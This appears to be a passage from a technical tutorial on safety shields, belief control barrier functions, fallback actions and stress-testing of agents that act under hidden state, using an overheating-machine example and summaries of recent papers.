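The shields of Carr and colleagues need a correct list of possible transitions, but not their correct probabilities. If the only rule is to avoid certain states, the list may include transitions that never occur, since these only make the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because the only listed route to the goal might depend on a transition that never occurs.

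Leaving out a real transition removes the guarantee in both cases. Suppose the pump can occasionally raise the water by two levels and the model omits this. When the possible levels are {1, 2}, the shield permits pumping, and a tank at level 2 can overflow without warning. Leaving out a possible signal can also remove the guarantee. If the float switch can stick but the model assumes it can't, a "normal" reading removes level 3 from the set even when the water is at that level.

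When the model omits something, the set of possible states sometimes becomes empty, because no state in the model can explain the latest signal. An agent should treat an empty set as an alarm, since the shield has no rule for it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the related problem of a shield that has to react to situations its model had ruled out. In the paper's driving simulator, a deliberately conservative model was good enough to enforce the safety rules, but it needed tuning for the application. Delayed signals made the shield even more conservative, because more can have happened since the last signal arrived.

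### Keeping most of the belief out of danger

A less strict safeguard uses the belief but allows a small, stated risk. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) does this with belief control barrier functions.

An ordinary control barrier function applies when the agent can see the state. It restricts how fast a safety margin *h*, such as the number of degrees below a temperature limit, may shrink. For example, a rule might let the temperature rise by at most a tenth of the remaining margin per step, which allows 0.5 degrees when the margin is 5 and 0.1 when it is 1. For noisy systems, Vahs and colleagues use 1/*h*, which grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, and restrict its expected growth.

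When the state is hidden, the method represents the belief by particles and records the smallest margin each particle has had since the last measurement. The safety filter ranks the particles by this number and ignores a few of those in most danger. With 1,000 particles and a risk limit of 1%, it ignores 9 and protects the other 991. It then picks the control that is closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the barrier condition for every protected particle.

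The number 991 comes from the conformal method that Kim and colleagues applied to recorded spills, applied here to particles. If the particles are independent draws from the correct belief, the chance that the true state does worse than every protected particle is at most 1%. The ranking accounts for the limited number of particles, but it can't correct a wrong belief.

In the drifting temperature example, the Kalman filter's calculated error is 0.31 degrees, so keeping 99% of its belief below a limit means keeping the estimate 0.72 degrees below it. But during the steady rise described earlier, the estimate lags the true temperature by 0.48 degrees, so at that margin the chance that the machine is already over the limit is about 22%, not 1%.

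### How long the guarantee lasts

The risk limit applies to each interval between measurements. With a limit of *δ*, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for *M* intervals is (1 − *δ*)^*M*. At five measurements per second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so a 1% limit guarantees only a 0.61 probability of staying safe throughout.

To guarantee 99% for the whole run, the designer has to set *δ* = 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.0002, which requires about 5,000 particles. The paper's formula for this step appears to contain an error. As printed, it would give a limit of almost 9% per interval and a guarantee of only 1% for the run.

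The guarantee also requires a control that satisfies all the conditions at once, which may not exist if the particles form groups that need opposite responses. It further assumes that a new measurement never turns an acceptably safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues did not observe such a case in their tests, but a hidden danger can easily produce one. In the earlier example, a single warning light raised the belief that the machine was hot from 0.25 to 0.46.

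### Results in simulation and on a floating robot

The full controller combined the safety filter with a simple controller that heads for the goal and a learned one that gathers information. The table shows the percentages of 100 simulated runs in which the robot reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both. In the first task, the robot gets its most accurate measurements at the edge of the unsafe region. In the second, it has to find its position from its distance to an antenna.

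| Controller | Edge task: reached / safe / both | Antenna task: reached / safe / both |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 99 / 100 / 99 | 95 / 98 / 95 |
| Without information gathering | 51 / 100 / 51 | 5 / 98 / 5 |
| Without safety filter | 100 / 3 / 3 | 97 / 41 / 40 |
| Best tree-search planner | 66 / 79 / 56 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

The middle rows are the best evidence because they change one component at a time. The safety filter kept the robot safe with or without information gathering, but the robot often stayed too uncertain to reach the goal when it didn't gather information. The comparison with tree search is weaker evidence because the tree search planners were built to limit average cost instead of the probability of failure.

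In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to raise the risk limit to 10% per interval because the robot would not have moved otherwise. Over 50 intervals, this limit guarantees only about a 0.5% chance of staying safe, but the robot stayed safe in 87–97% of runs, depending on the settings.

The controller was also tested on a real platform that floats on air bearings and had to find its way by detecting impacts. It used 8,000 particles and ran a safety check 50 times per second. The platform bumped into a wall to reduce its uncertainty, then passed through a narrow corridor. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for a real robot, but the paper gives no success rate. The velocity measurements also came from a motion-capture system, with noise added, and a robot that had lost its cameras would not have such a system.

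### Fallback actions

Every safeguard of this kind needs a fallback action for when it rejects the agent's choice. The fallback has to be safe in every regime, because the agent does not know which regime it is in. For example, if an obstacle may be on the left or the right of the road, swerving to either side is safe in only one case, but braking may be safe in both.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a similar requirement for a setting where an adversary represents the unknown part of the environment. Whichever actions the agent has taken under the shield so far, it must still have at least one strategy that satisfies the safety rule against every adversary.

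Cautious operation is a good fallback for the machine because it does no damage in either regime. A shutdown might be worse if it also stopped the coolant pump and ruined a hot machine. A designer must also consider harm in the cool regime, because about 70% of the alarms at a belief of 0.2 are false, so the machine will usually be cool when the fallback starts.

The fallback must also work when the alarm comes late. Suppose again that the temperature rises by 0.05 degrees per step, and that it keeps rising for 20 steps after the agent turns cautious. The agent has to allow for 1 degree of further rise, 0.48 degrees of lag in the estimate, and, at 99% confidence, 1.26 degrees for the remaining estimation error and 20 steps of random movement combined. It should therefore turn cautious when its estimate is about 2.7 degrees below the limit, rather than 0.72 degrees.

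A cautious design keeps the fallback always available instead of waiting for an alarm. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) does this for an agent whose safety rules change as it moves. At each step, the shield treats everything the agent can't observe as unsafe and keeps the agent inside the region it can observe, much as a driver in fog goes slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road. The paper proves that the agent then always has a safe action.

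### Forcing the hidden variable to change

Separate tests of the filter, the policy and the safeguard can miss failures that arise when they work together. Designers should therefore also test the whole agent in a simulator, where they can change the hidden variable at will.

The designer lets the machine run cool long enough for the agent's belief to settle, then switches it to running hot. The time of the change should vary so that a learning agent can't memorise it, and some cool periods should be much longer than others. The designer records how long the agent takes to become cautious. The same test works for an agent that never outputs a belief, because the designer judges the agent by its actions.

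The designer should measure the spread of detection delays as well as their average. With a CUSUM threshold of ln 1,000, roughly one delay in twenty is longer than 60 steps, twice the average. The designer should also count the spells that end before the agent reacts. If the average includes only detected spells, an agent that misses the difficult ones looks faster than it is. The designer can measure the false-alarm rate in long runs without any change.

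To check whether the agent's beliefs are calibrated, the designer groups steps with similar beliefs. Among steps where the agent puts the probability of "hot" near 0.2, the machine should be hot about 20% of the time. The machine must switch at its natural rates during this test, because a forced schedule changes how often it is hot. For example, an agent that sees only the newest signal should believe "hot" with probability 1/3 when the light is on. If a schedule kept the machine hot half the time, the machine would be hot on 71% of those steps, and the agent's correct belief would appear far too low.

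The tested agent, the oracle and an agent with the exact filter should all face the same sequences of regimes and signals. The oracle earns 0.9 per step and the agent with the exact filter earns about 0.82, so the weak light accounts for a loss of about 0.08. If the tested agent earns 0.70, its own errors account for a further loss of about 0.12. The designer should record damage separately from reward, since two agents with equal rewards may cause very different amounts of damage.

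| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The delay keeps growing as the preceding cool period gets longer | The agent treats the regime as fixed, so old evidence accumulates |
| The belief is accurate but the reward is low | The policy uses the wrong caution threshold |
| Beliefs are too extreme in both directions | The agent counts correlated signals as independent evidence |
| The agent does well with one type of change and badly with another | Training covered too few kinds of change |
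| The agent detects heat when the light is equally likely in both regimes | The simulator reveals the regime in some unintended way |

### Changing the rates and the signals

The designer should repeat the test under conditions the agent does not expect. If heating becomes ten times rarer, a fixed-filter agent's delay after a long cool period should hardly change, because the delay depends on the rate the filter assumes. Its calibration should get much worse, with the machine hot in only about 2% of the steps where the agent's belief that it is hot is 0.2.

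Weaker signals are a harder test. If the light in a hot machine fades to 35%, a filter still set to 50% will miss most hot spells. The designer should compare it with an exact filter set to 35%. If the exact filter also misses most hot spells, the machine needs a better sensor, but if it detects them in time, the agent needs a better model or broader training.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, ran a test of this kind on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting two pillars. The arm could not observe the pillars' radius, which was 3 cm during training and increased to as much as 5.5 cm in the tests.

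The arm trained with only a collision penalty passed within 1 cm of the pillars, and at the largest radius it succeeded safely in fewer than 10% of runs. Hao then added a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar. With it, the arm kept about 4.8 cm away and succeeded safely in more than 88% of runs at every radius tested, though its path was about 19% longer. The arm never estimated the radius, so this safeguard needs no belief, but it works only while the pillars grow by less than the margin. The pillars stayed the same size throughout each run, so the test does not measure how quickly an agent detects a change.

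### How many changes to force

A designer must first define a miss, such as a hot spell in which the agent is still bold after 60 steps. The 3/*n* rule for accident-free trials also applies to forced changes. If the agent misses none of 300 independent changes, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 changes without a miss. If the agent misses one change, a 1% limit requires about 474 changes instead of 300.

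These are minimum numbers, and a good agent can still fail the test. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 changes without a miss. The numbers also apply to each condition separately. If the agent misses heat only after very long cool periods, testing it on 300 changes after short ones will not detect that weakness. Testing a learning method also requires several training runs, because one successful agent does not show that the next will succeed.

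Forcing changes during testing saves the most time when the danger is rare. At its natural rate, the machine takes about 1.8 million steps to heat up 3,000 times. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance per step would take 3 billion steps, on average, to occur that often. The test gives a miss rate per change, so the designer has to multiply it by the real frequency of changes to find how often the agent will miss one in use.

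### What a simulator cannot show

Simulating more changes can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. If the shield and the simulator come from the same incomplete model, the shield will pass every test. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) guarantees safety only in a "compatible" environment, one that meets the shield's assumptions. The simulator also can't show how often the real machine overheats, how its light will age or whether the damage estimate of 3 per step is right.

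Recordings from the real machine can test the signal model, but only for the actions the operator took. Where it is safe, the designer can heat a real machine with a technician ready to intervene, then compare the measured delays with the simulated ones. If the real delays are much longer, the designer should correct the signal model before relying on the simulated miss rate.
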